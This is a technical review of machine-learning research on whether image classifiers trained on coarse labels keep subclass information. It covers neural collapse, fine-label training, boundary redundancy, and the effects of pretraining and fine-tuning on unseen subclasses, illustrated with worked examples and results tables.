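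Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such differences without using subject labels. Their method learns a representation that places questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors within each neighbourhood. They applied it to 12 language models on four datasets and found an overconfident region and an underconfident one. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, calibration error in the worse region was at least 6 points higher than overall. That region contained 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling improved overall calibration but was less reliable within these regions, and it often worsened calibration on examples that were already well calibrated. Correcting confidence region by region worked better, but it requires examples with known answers from each region, which a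 developer does not have for an unseen subclass.

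## Whether networks trained on coarse labels still represent the subclasses

Su and colleagues suggested that training on coarse labels pulls the subclasses of a superclass together in the network's representation. How close they get matters to anyone who may later want to treat the subclasses differently. If poodles and terriers have the same representation, no new output layer can separate them, and the developer has to retrain the rest of the network. If a small difference remains, a few labelled photographs might be enough to train an output layer that separates them.

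### Neural collapse

Networks usually go on changing after they classify every training example correctly. Representations of examples with the same label contract towards their average, a tendency that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and called neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure it with the ratio

NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where C is the number of labels. The matrix Σ_W describes how much representations vary around the average for their own label, and Σ_B how much those averages vary around the overall average. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, the matrix counterpart of dividing, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If each representation is a single number, NC₁ is the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance, and then by C.

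Suppose dogs average 5 on that single number and cats average −5. Half of the dogs are terriers, clustered around 4.9, and half are poodles, clustered around 5.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each cluster. The cats are equally spread out. The within-class variance is 0.1² + 0.02² = 0.0104, the between-class variance is 25, and

NC₁ = 0.0104 / (2 × 25) ≈ 0.0002

By this measure the dogs have almost completely collapsed. But the gap between the two breeds is ten times the spread within each breed, so a threshold at 5 separates the two breeds almost perfectly.

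If the representations within a class don't vary at all, every dog image has the same representation and the breeds can't be distinguished. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this in *Perfectly Balanced* for supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes the others apart. If the training representations collapse fully, then with enough data a classifier built on them will almost never be clearly more confident in the right subclass than in the wrong one.

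Several theoretical studies gave some reason to expect full collapse. They had derived it from simplified models in which each representation can take any value, regardless of the image. Only the labels matter in such a model, so the representations of poodles and terriers would have to merge.

### Ten classes merged into five

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on the five merged labels until it made no training errors. NC₁ fell towards zero, as the theory predicts.

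The researchers also tracked the average squared distance between the representations of each pair of original classes. Representations of images from the same original class moved closer together first, and those of the two classes under each merged label did so later. Even at the end of training, airplane images were closer on average to other airplane images than to dog images.

To see how much of the original division they could recover, the researchers compressed the training representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They used k-means to divide the points under each merged label into two clusters, which gave ten new labels. They then fitted a linear layer to the network's full representations using these labels and tested it on new photographs. The layer identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well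 as the same network trained on all ten labels. The researchers had to know that there were ten classes, but they used the true labels only to decide which cluster to call "airplane" and which "dog".

The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The evidence for this longer run is the distances and a plot of one merged pair, and does not include a repeat of the accuracy test.

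In a reverse experiment, the researchers randomly split each original class into two labels, making twenty. The representations first formed ten clusters based on the content of the images, and only later began to separate by the twenty labels. Some of the ten-class structure remained at the end.

### A proof for four clusters

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also prove that a small network with one hidden layer can represent subclasses differently even when they share a label. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions from the origin. Two clusters have the label +1 and two have −1. After a certain number of training steps, two examples from the same cluster have much more similar representations than two examples from different clusters with the same label.

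The main step of the proof shows that the network's units come to respond more strongly to the cluster centres than to the random noise in individual examples. Each cluster then produces its own pattern of responses, although the labels never distinguish it from its partner. The theorem requires many input dimensions and relatively few examples. It covers only a limited number of training steps, during which the units' responses stay small, so it does not show that these patterns persist late in training.

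### Similar subclasses are harder to separate

The main experiment may have been unusually easy, because an airplane and a dog have little in common. The researchers therefore trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, whose subclasses are related. In one vehicle superclass, the representation mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters, while the other three invertebrates in their superclass were more distinct. When the researchers merged the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better.

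Simulations gave the same result. The researchers trained a small network on eight Gaussian clusters merged in pairs and varied the distance between the paired centres. The clusters in a pair remained distinct in the representation only if they were far enough apart in the input.

The network design matters too. DenseNet-121 also preserved the original classes of CIFAR-10, but VGG, an older design, showed no sign of them even early in training. The researchers could not explain why VGG differed.

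These results extend the reasoning behind GEORGE, the clustering method of Sohoni and colleagues, which relies on differences in accuracy between subclasses. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, subclasses were separable without such a difference. But two breeds of dog resemble each other, more like a bicycle and a motorcycle than an airplane and a dog, so the 93% figure is a poor guide to how well a developer could separate the breeds.

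### Recovering subclasses from one labelled photograph

Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, used the BREEDS tasks to measure how well subclasses can be recovered. They trained ResNet-50 on the superclass labels using all the subclasses, including those BREEDS normally holds out. They then froze the network and used one labelled photograph of each subclass to fit a new output layer that distinguishes all the subclasses at once (68 in Living-17, for example).

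Even if a fully collapsed network recognised every superclass, it would be right only 25% of the time on this test. Each Living-17 superclass has four subclasses, and the new layer would have to give all their photographs the same answer. The table compares this limit with the measured accuracy.

| Task | Limit under full collapse | Coarse labels, 200 epochs | Coarse labels, 800 epochs | Fine labels, 200 epochs |
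|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 25% | 33.8% | 29.1% | 59.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 25% | 33.5% | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Entity-13 | 5% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 50.2% |
| Entity-30 | 12.5% | 24.0% | 20.6% | 56.5% |

The coarse-trained networks scored above the limit on every task, so they had kept some information about the subclasses. But they scored far below networks trained on the subclass labels, and longer coarse training made them worse. This fits a gradual collapse that was still incomplete after 800 epochs.

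Bukchin and colleagues also report an easier test with five subclasses drawn at random, on which the coarse-trained network scored 85.1% for Living-17. That score is weak evidence that the network can tell apart subclasses of the same superclass, because about 61% of such draws contain no two subclasses that share one. When all the candidate subclasses came from a single superclass, accuracy was only 37.0%, against 25% for guessing.

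Part of the loss of subclass information occurs close to the output. In another version, the researchers placed two extra layers between the representation and the output during training, then discarded them before the test. Accuracy within a superclass rose to 46.6%. A developer who expects to split a label later may therefore get better results from an earlier layer than from the last one.

Coarse labels lowered scores much less on CIFAR-100. Two versions of the coarse-trained network scored 26% and 27% on all 100 subclasses, and the fine-trained versions scored 27% and 29%. But with only one labelled photograph per subclass, even a good representation gives low scores, which may hide differences between the networks.

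### Training methods that keep subclasses apart

Bukchin and colleagues also developed ANCOR, a training method that preserves differences within a superclass by adding a second task. The network has to match two altered copies of a photograph and distinguish them from other photographs in the same superclass. This would normally conflict with the main task, which pulls all photographs of dogs towards one direction in the representation. ANCOR therefore ignores how far each photograph is from that direction and compares only which side it lies on. Accuracy on all 68 subclasses of Living-17 rose from 33.8% to 45.1%, and to 58.2% with 800 epochs of training.

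Spreading the representations out is not enough. Chen and colleagues point out that a training loss that depends only on spread stays the same if two dogs swap places, so it does not push poodles closer to other poodles. They found that two spread-out representations differed by 35.4 points in how well they transferred to subclasses. Their method adds an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the image, so that images with similar details get similar representations. It improved subclass accuracy by an average of 11.1 points over supervised contrastive training on five datasets. It was also 7.7 points better than earlier work at identifying the groups on which a classifier did badly.

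### Features that appear early and fade

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) suggests why subclass information declines under supervised contrastive training. It analyses a linear model in which one feature separates dogs from cats and another separates fluffy animals from the rest. Every solution with the lowest possible loss gives all the training dogs the same representation. Some of these solutions still distinguish fluffy dogs from other dogs in new photographs, but the solution with the smallest weights does not.

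Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find simple solutions of this kind. Xue and colleagues prove that it learns some subclass features early in training, and in their experiments the network later loses them. In one simulation, all four combinations of species and fluffiness were clearly separate at epoch 45. The two groups of dogs then merged, and so did the two groups of cats.

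Complete loss seems less common in practice. In a comparison by Bukchin and colleagues, supervised contrastive training scored 35.1% on Living-17 and 28.6% on Entity-13 after 200 epochs, well above the limits for full collapse. However, the comparison used a layer before the discarded ones, where more subclass information should remain.

The size of a representation can also affect how much it keeps beyond what the labels require. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) distinguishes the information a task requires from other information a network keeps. In one simulation, the input contained a five-valued variable that did not affect the correct label. Sevetlidis trained networks on the labels, froze their representations, and fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the variable. The probe was right 20.0% of the time on a narrow representation,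 no better than guessing, and 31.3% of the time on a wider one. A probe on a wide network with random, untrained weights reached 34.7%, so the trained wide network had probably kept some information from its input without learning anything about the variable.

Sevetlidis repeated the test on photographs of 277 species from iNaturalist, starting from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. After training on the 40 biological families, a linear probe identified the species 42.9% of the time. When the representation had 64 numbers instead of 512, accuracy fell to 31.5%, although probes for the family did slightly better. Training on species labels instead gave 54.2% accuracy. But the pretrained network scored 46.2% before this training, so much of the species information probably came from ImageNet's fine labels, and training on families removed a little of it. A low probe score does not prove that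 information is absent, because a more complex classifier might find it.

Coarse training can improve a representation in other ways. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on as few as eight broad classes and compared them with 4.7 million human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. The eight-class networks matched the judgments better than networks trained on 1,000 classes. The comparison covered 1,854 kinds of object, so a network could score well by separating animals, food and vehicles. It did not test whether the networks could tell similar subclasses apart. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that fine-grained recognition needs further learning.

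### Language models and feature splitting

The standard account of neural collapse is hard to apply to language models. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the conditions under which collapse normally appears, including equally common classes and labels without noise. A language model learns to predict the next word, so each word in its vocabulary acts as a class. Neither condition holds, because some words are much more common than others and the same text can be followed by different words.

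Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for fine distinctions in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. For instance, a feature for dogs might be replaced by separate features for poodles and terriers.

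The autoencoder receives only the model's activations, so a split that matches real subclasses shows that the activations already distinguished them. This is weak evidence about training on coarse labels, however, because a language model's training text mentions poodles and terriers by name. A larger dictionary can also divide gradual variation at arbitrary points, so researchers need to check each split against independently labelled examples.

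### Why a new subclass can still look familiar

Subclasses can remain distinguishable in a representation even though Su and colleagues could not use distance in it to flag new ones. Separating terriers from poodles requires only a consistent difference between two groups that are both in the data. But a distance-based method can flag a Dalmatian only if the Dalmatian lies further from a reference point than familiar dogs do.

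In the earlier example, terriers lie around 4.9 and poodles around 5.1, so the centre of "dog" is 5. Suppose a Dalmatian lands at exactly 5. A detector that measures distance from the centre will rank it as the most typical dog. The Dalmatian would stand out if the detector measured distance from each breed's centre instead, because it is five standard deviations from both. A developer could find the breed centres by clustering, but only if the breeds form clear clusters.

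This would explain why the distance score did slightly worse than guessing, but nobody has tested it directly on those networks. Su and colleagues' own explanation, that coarse labels pull the subclasses together, has some support. When they replaced their ImageNet-25 network with one pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 fine classes, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.75. The pretrained network had learned separate labels for the seen subclasses, which should have kept them apart. But it had also trained on many other classes and more images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the finer labels.

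The choice of subclasses probably contributes as well. Su and colleagues used natural superclasses, whose subclasses overlap more than airplanes and dogs do. Complete collapse is the least likely explanation, because Bukchin and colleagues recovered some subclass information on two of the same superclass sets.

It is less clear whether the representation separates unseen subclasses from each other. Bukchin and colleagues trained on half of the Living-17 subclasses and then gave the network one labelled photograph of each of the others. The coarse-trained network scored 43.1% on a benign split and 36.7% on an adversarial one. Each superclass had two new subclasses, so a network that recognised every superclass and guessed between its two new subclasses would have scored 50%. The network's scores could come entirely from recognising superclasses.

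### What remains available for a later split

A network can represent a difference between inputs that doesn't affect its output. The output is f(x) = c(h(x)), where h(x) is the representation and c is the output layer. In full neural collapse, the output layer's weights line up with the class averages of h(x), so small variations in other directions have almost no effect on the output. Terriers and poodles can therefore differ consistently in h(x) while the network labels both "dog" with the same confidence.

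If a value is attached to the network's output, two subclasses with the same output get the same value, even if the network represents them differently. Suppose the railway that admits dogs decides to exclude Great Danes. If its training photographs included Great Danes labelled "dog", the network may already represent them differently from other dogs, and the railway could try to find them by clustering or labelling a few examples. But until someone fits a new output and changes the rule, every Great Dane that the network labels "dog" will still be admitted.

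If the training photographs contained no Great Danes, there is no cluster of them to find. The railway would need new photographs of Great Danes to learn whether the network separates them from other dogs. If it doesn't, the railway would have to retrain more than the output layer.

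## Training with finer labels than the task needs

If the developer knows the breeds in the training photographs, they can use them as labels, even if the task only requires "dog" or "cat". To get the coarse answer, the developer adds up the network's probabilities for all the dog breeds and compares the total with the total for cats. The developer can also train the network on the breeds first and then fine-tune it (train it further) on the coarse labels.

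*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that learned to recognize very specific skin diseases and then matched dermatologists at separating benign lesions from malignant ones. The chest X-ray program trained on 124 findings uses the same approach. Breed labels also make a rule easier to change. If "Great Dane" is a label, the railway can exclude Great Danes by leaving their probability out of the total for permitted dogs.

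### Splitting the loss

Let p(z) be the probability that the network gives to an example's true subclass z, and P(y) the total probability it gives to all the subclasses of the true superclass y. The usual loss for training on subclasses is −log p(z), with natural logarithms. Since p(z) equals P(y) multiplied by p(z)/P(y), Pirovano and colleagues can split this loss into two parts:

−log p(z) = −log P(y) − log(p(z)/P(y))

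The coarse loss, −log P(y), depends only on the total probability assigned to "dog", while the within-class loss, −log(p(z)/P(y)), depends on the share of that probability assigned to the correct breed.

Suppose the photograph shows a poodle, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.4 to poodle, 0.3 to terrier and 0.3 to cat. The total for "dog" is 0.7, so the coarse loss is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36. The within-class loss is −log(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.56. Their sum is −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. If the network were trained only on "dog" and "cat", its loss would not include the 0.56.

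Reducing the within-class loss can help or hurt the coarse answer. When there are few training examples, many networks fit the coarse labels equally well, and the extra term favours those that also separate the breeds. But training can also reduce the within-class loss while raising the coarse loss. If the probabilities change to 0.45 for poodle, 0.04 for terrier and 0.51 for cat, the within-class loss falls to 0.09 and the coarse loss rises to 0.71. The sum falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but the coarse answer is now "cat". Pirovano and colleagues suggest giving the within-class loss less weight to control this trade-off, but leave testing this to future work.

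### Common and rare features

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, prove for a simplified network one possible reason why learning breeds should help to tell dogs from cats. They develop this explanation in a later version, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024).

In their model, an image is a set of patches. An easy image of a dog has some patches with a feature common to all dogs, such as the shape of the ears, and some with a feature of its breed, such as a poodle's coat. The rest are noise. In a hard image, such as a close-up of fur, noise replaces the feature common to all dogs, and a few patches contain faint traces of the feature common to cats.

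Suppose the training images show 100 breeds of dog in equal numbers. Every easy image of a dog contains the common feature, but only one in 100 contains the poodle's coat. If the label is just "dog", training strengthens the network's response to the common feature about 100 times as fast. The network can soon classify the training images by the common feature alone, so the loss approaches zero while the response to the poodle's coat is still very weak. Hong and colleagues prove that such a network makes almost no errors on easy images, but that its error rate on hard ones stays above a fixed level for any practical length of training.

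With breed labels, every easy image labelled "poodle" contains both features. The network learns the two features at about the same speed, and its error rate becomes small on hard images too.

The proof covers a two-layer network with a separate group of units for each label. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the features are equally strong and uncorrelated. The number of subclasses must be fairly large, but not too large relative to the dimension of the patches. All the training images are easy, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the effect.

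The theorem also assumes that training and test images come from the same subclasses, so it does not cover a breed absent from training, such as the Dalmatian. If a Dalmatian photograph shows the common feature, a network trained on coarse labels can already classify it. If not, classifying it would require the Dalmatian's own feature, which neither network has learned. Breed labels would therefore not help with new breeds in this model. Real breeds share features that the model leaves out, such as short coats and long legs, so experiments are needed to test whether breed labels help with real new breeds.

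### Experiments on ImageNet and iNaturalist

Hong and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on the 12.7 million training images of ImageNet-21k. They repeated the training with coarser and coarser labels, replacing each original label with a category further up the WordNet hierarchy. They then adapted each network to the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet, either by fine-tuning all of it or by retraining only the last layer.

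| Labels in the first stage | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% | 75.7% |
| 519 | 77.5% | 69.0% |
| 160 | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| 38 | 72.8% | 57.4% |

A network trained on standard ImageNet alone reached 77.9%, so the much larger collection did not help when its labels were very coarse. However, only the top three rows have more labels than the final task. The 21,843 labels also include most of the 1,000 classes in that task, so part of their advantage may come from training the network directly on those classes.

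A second test avoids this problem by using the same images throughout. The task is only to classify whether each image shows a living thing. The error rate was 7.90% when the network trained on that task alone and 6.56% when it first trained on all 21,843 labels. Hong and colleagues ran the first stage of training only once for each set of labels because of the resources it required.

They repeated their tests more often on iNaturalist, using 500,000 photographs and 11 broad superclasses. The baseline network used the 11 coarse labels in both stages of training, so it trained for as long as the others, and its error rate was 5.25%. Training first on 273 finer labels reduced this to 4.83%, and 1,103 labels gave the best result, 4.79%. With 6,485 labels the error rate rose slightly to 4.84%. A larger network's error rate fell less, from 4.43% to 4.20%.

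The finer labels also have to divide the images in a relevant way. Random labels raised the error above 6%. Hong and colleagues also tried clusters of similar images as labels, much as GEORGE uses clusters in place of unknown subclasses. Clustering within each superclass reduced the error to 5.14% at best. Clustering the whole dataset, so that a cluster could mix superclasses, always gave a higher error than the baseline.

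On standard ImageNet, splitting each class into clusters did not improve accuracy on the 1,000 classes, and splitting classes at random gave about the same accuracy. Hong and colleagues attribute this to having too few images, since each class has only about 1,000 to divide among its clusters.

These results support using consistent, relevant subclass labels with enough images for each. They fit the theory of common and rare features but do not test it directly, because they measure overall error rather than error on images that lack the common features. Earlier, *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that the benefit of fine labels on CIFAR-100 shrank as the number of superclasses rose from 5 to 20, and was negligible beyond 15. This also fits the theory, since a network with more superclasses to separate may need to learn many of the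 extra features anyway.

### Boundary redundancy

Pirovano and colleagues found that finer labels can also reduce accuracy. They used several standard image datasets, which covered digits, Japanese characters, clothes, or animals and vehicles. In each dataset, they grouped eight classes into two superclasses of four, then trained small networks on either the two coarse labels or the eight fine ones.

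In all four cases, training with fine labels gave better coarse accuracy when the training set was small, but coarse labels caught up or did better as it grew. On the small sets, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the one trained with fine labels did better on new images. On the larger sets, the network with fine labels began to make more coarse errors even on its training images, which suggests that it lacked the capacity to separate all eight subclasses. Adding more units to the network improved the results with fine labels relative to those with coarse labels. The ratio of parameters to training examples therefore seems to matter, though the point at which coarse labels caught up differed between datasets.

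Pirovano and colleagues use only four subclasses per superclass, so even a small training set has a fair number of examples of each. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that subclasses need enough images. A developer with little data might benefit from a few finer labels but do worse with hundreds.

The grouping of the subclasses also matters. If the subclasses are dogs, cats, cars and trucks, a network can separate animals from vehicles by detecting paws or wheels, without telling dogs from cats. Training on all four labels forces it to learn that extra boundary, which doesn't help with the coarse task. Pirovano and colleagues call this high boundary redundancy. If the task is instead to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network has to tell dogs from cats anyway. The fine labels then require much the same boundaries as the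 coarse ones, so redundancy is low.

In tests on such groupings, fine labels consistently improved accuracy when redundancy was low but never when it was high. With an intermediate grouping, they helped only on smaller training sets. The clearest benefit came from a grouping that people would be unlikely to choose, since they tend to group things that look alike. This weakens the case for using fine labels on natural categories.

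To vary redundancy precisely, the researchers created points on eight concentric circles. The coarse label alternates between A and B from one circle to the next, and each coarse class has four subclasses. If every circle is its own subclass, both sets of labels require the same boundaries and the redundancy is 0. If 30% of each circle belongs to another subclass of the same coarse class, the redundancy is 0.3, and the network has to learn divisions within each circle that do not help separate A from B. Redundancy reaches its maximum of 0.75 when each circle is split equally among the four subclasses of its coarse class.

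With zero redundancy, training on fine labels never did worse than training on coarse ones, and it did better when data were scarce. As redundancy rose, the advantage shrank and disappeared at smaller training set sizes. The circles are good evidence that the arrangement of the subclasses causes the difference, because the coarse task was the same throughout.

For real images, however, Pirovano and colleagues have no general way to measure redundancy. They use rough substitutes, such as how well a linear classifier does on the coarse task. Fine labels tend to help less when that classifier does better.

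It is also unclear how far these findings apply to large networks. Convolutional networks, which are standard for images, gained more from fine labels when redundancy was low, as expected. But for AlexNet, the largest network tested, the effect of the ratio of parameters to data reversed when the ratio was very high, and the researchers cannot yet explain why. The "living thing" result is also hard to reconcile with the expected effect of redundancy. Fine labels reduced the error, even though a network does not need to tell poodles from terriers to recognise a living thing, which suggests high redundancy. Living things include trees and insects as well as dogs, so the boundary around them may be more complex than it sounds.

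### Do finer labels help with unseen subclasses?

Hong et al. and Pirovano et al. measured accuracy on new images of subclasses that were in the training data, so their results don't cover subclasses missing from training. For example, a network trained to label poodles, terriers and cats has no output for a Dalmatian and must divide its probability among those three labels. If it gives 0.3 to poodle, 0.3 to terrier and 0.4 to cat, the total for "dog" is 0.6 and the coarse answer is right, even though "cat" is the most probable single label. Experiments are needed to determine whether the total for "dog" is usually large enough.

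Su and colleagues tested this as a check on their main experiments. They trained networks from scratch on the seen subclasses, using subclass labels, then froze the weights and fitted a new output layer for the superclasses. They compared these networks with ones trained only on superclass labels, and tested both on held-out subclasses.

Training with fine labels hardly changed the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen subclasses. For ResNet-50, the gap was 32.4 points with coarse labels and 31.6 with fine labels on Living-17, and 38.6 and 38.2 on Non-living-26. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, fine labels narrowed the gap in six, widened it in five and left it the same in one, never changing it by more than 2.7 points. Because the compared networks had similar accuracy, fine labels did not generally improve accuracy on unseen subclasses either. Overconfidence on those subclasses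 also stayed about the same in most cases.

This is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only two or three seen subclasses per superclass, and each result comes from a single run. Learning to tell two breeds apart may not require many new features. The experiment does not rule out a benefit from dozens of breed labels, and on iNaturalist, hundreds of finer labels worked best.

Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport*, provide more evidence that a large gap can remain between accuracy on seen and unseen subclasses. They trained networks on fine labels, added up the probabilities to get coarse predictions, and tested those predictions on held-out subclasses. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 86.2% for seen subclasses and 43.1% for unseen ones. On iNaturalist, it was 94.6% for seen subclasses and 38.8%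 for unseen ones.

On the BREEDS tasks the average drop was much smaller, from 93.9% to 82.4%. Santurkar and colleagues' networks, which were trained on coarse labels, lost far more. This difference more likely comes from how the researchers split the data or trained the networks than from the fine labels, because Su and colleagues' networks were also trained on fine labels and had gaps of 30 to 39 points on two of the same tasks.

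Zeng and colleagues also tried to teach the network how the subclasses are related. They added a loss term that rewards placing classes close together in the representation if they are close in the category hierarchy. The best versions raised accuracy on unseen subclasses by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, 1.1 on BREEDS and 2.2 on iNaturalist, though one version lowered it by 1.9 on iNaturalist.

Training on more subclasses reduced errors on unseen ones, even without finer labels. If the railway wants to extend its permission to breeds missing from its photographs, it would therefore probably do better to collect pictures of more breeds than to label the breeds it already has.

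Labels coarser than the task needs may also help a little. Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, trained networks to predict a broad category such as "carnivore" as well as the superclass "dog", without breed labels. The later layers trained only on images whose broad category the network had predicted correctly. Accuracy on unseen subclasses improved by up to 3%.

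The average distance in the hierarchy between the predicted and correct categories also fell, by up to 11%. Mukherjee and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of how harmful a mistake is, so calling a dog a wolf counts as less serious than calling it a salamander. But distance may not reflect harm once a system attaches values to the labels. If the railway admits dogs and bans wolves, it will refuse entry to a Dalmatian labelled "wolf", however close dogs and wolves are in the hierarchy.

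## What large-scale pretraining does to the gap on unseen subclasses

Most developers now build an image classifier by adapting a pretrained network to their own labels. If the railway builds its dog classifier this way, the network may label Dalmatians much better than one trained from random weights. This could be because pretraining supplied features that Dalmatians share with poodles and terriers, such as muzzle shape, or because the pretraining data contained Dalmatians.

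Pretraining could raise a dog classifier's score on Dalmatians, a breed missing from its labeled training data, either because the pretraining data included Dalmatians or because the model learned features that breeds share. Only shared features would help with a breed missing from both datasets. A good score on held-out subclasses is therefore evidence about performance on new subclasses only if the held-out ones were also missing from the pretraining data.

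### What the pretraining data already contain

The subclasses in the BREEDS tasks are not unseen for most pretrained networks, because they all come from ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes. A network pretrained on those labels has already been trained to recognize papillons as a class. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, for example by matching two altered copies of the same photograph. If the photographs came from ImageNet, such a network has still been trained on images of papillons, but without labels identifying them as dogs.

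Pretraining on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes leaves out the held-out subclasses of ImageNet-25, which appear only in the larger ImageNet collection. Pretraining on that larger collection includes them. Most of the 3,427 held-out iNaturalist species can't have had their own label among the 1,000 classes, but many probably appear in captioned pictures from the web.

Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy improved consistently when they moved from networks pretrained on standard ImageNet to ones pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, and again with a still larger dataset. The larger datasets may have produced better features, included more of the test's subclasses, or both, and these results don't show which caused the gains.

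Pretraining can also help with subclasses that are rare in the developer's own data, such as water birds on land. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) cites the explanation that pretrained networks generalize better from the few examples that contradict a spurious correlation. An unseen subclass doesn't get this benefit because it provides no such examples.

### A control with subclasses outside the pretraining labels

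Su and colleagues ran a cleaner test on ImageNet-25, which has 383 training subclasses and 3,872 held-out ones. They compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the 25 coarse labels with one pretrained on the 1,000 standard classes. They froze the pretrained network and fitted a new output layer for the 25 labels.

| | From scratch | Pretrained and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap (points) | 30.3 | 28.0 |
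| Confidence gap (points) | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Calibration gap (points) | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, new subclasses | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, damaged photographs | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Detecting new subclasses by distance (guessing = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Pretraining hardly narrowed the accuracy gap. Su and colleagues report the gap for the pretrained network but not its accuracy on seen or unseen subclasses, so its accuracy on unseen subclasses may still have risen somewhat. Given the gap, that accuracy could be at most 72%, even if the network classified every photograph of the seen subclasses correctly. The network trained from scratch reached 60.7% on unseen subclasses.

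Confidence improved more, falling further on new subclasses, and the distance score became much better at detecting them. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person would catch more new subclasses with this network, although the calibration gap is still large at 12.8 points.

After pretraining, confidence fell by nearly the same amount for each point of accuracy lost on new subclasses as on damaged photographs. However, more than half of this convergence came from the damaged photographs, where confidence fell less per point lost than it had before pretraining.

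In the control, the researchers both pretrained the network and froze it. Freezing is unlikely to explain the result, because ResNet-50's calibration gap changed by at most 0.4 points in their fine-label experiment, where they also froze the network. That experiment used different datasets, though, and the gap changed by up to 5.4 points for other network designs.

The pretraining was also modest in scale. ImageNet's standard classes contain over a million photographs, and the network trained from scratch had already used nearly half a million of them. Pretraining therefore added finer labels and more classes, but not vastly more photographs.

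### Fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit

How a developer adapts a pretrained network also affects the gap. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning the whole network with retraining only the last layer (linear probing) on Living-17 and Entity-30. Both methods start from a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on ImageNet photographs. The table adds Santurkar and colleagues' results for the same architecture trained from scratch.

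| Accuracy (%) | Living-17, seen | Living-17, unseen | Entity-30, seen | Entity-30, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 92.4 | 58.2 | 89.3 | 51.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 96.5 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 63.2 |
| Last layer first, then fine-tuning | 97.8 | 82.6 | 93.7 | 62.3 |

Fine-tuning did better than last-layer retraining on the seen subclasses and worse on the unseen ones. Across ten kinds of shift, including changes of drawing style and of continent, accuracy on the shifted data averaged 59.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. Retraining the last layer and then fine-tuning did best, at 68.9%.

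Pretraining narrowed the gap on Living-17 from 34 points to 14 with last-layer retraining, far more than in Su and colleagues' control, probably because the pretraining photographs included the held-out subclasses. No training data labeled a papillon as a dog, however, so the network still had to generalize the label from bloodhounds and Pekinese. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies also differ in their tasks and in whether pretraining used labels.

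Kumar and colleagues trace the harm from fine-tuning to distorted features. In a small example of this, the representation is a single number, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the output is v · h. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has found good features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the output weight v starts at 0. x₂ is always 0 in the training examples but not in the new subclasses.

If the developer freezes the features, training raises v to 2, and the output is then correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes both v and b₁, but not b₂, because x₂ = 0 in every training example. With very small training steps, it ends at b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. Their product is 2, so the output is correct for every training example. But a new example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gets an output of 1.25 instead of 2, because v was fitted to the larger b₁ while b₂ stayed the same. If the developer retrains the last layer first,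 v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so the training error is zero and b₁ doesn't change.

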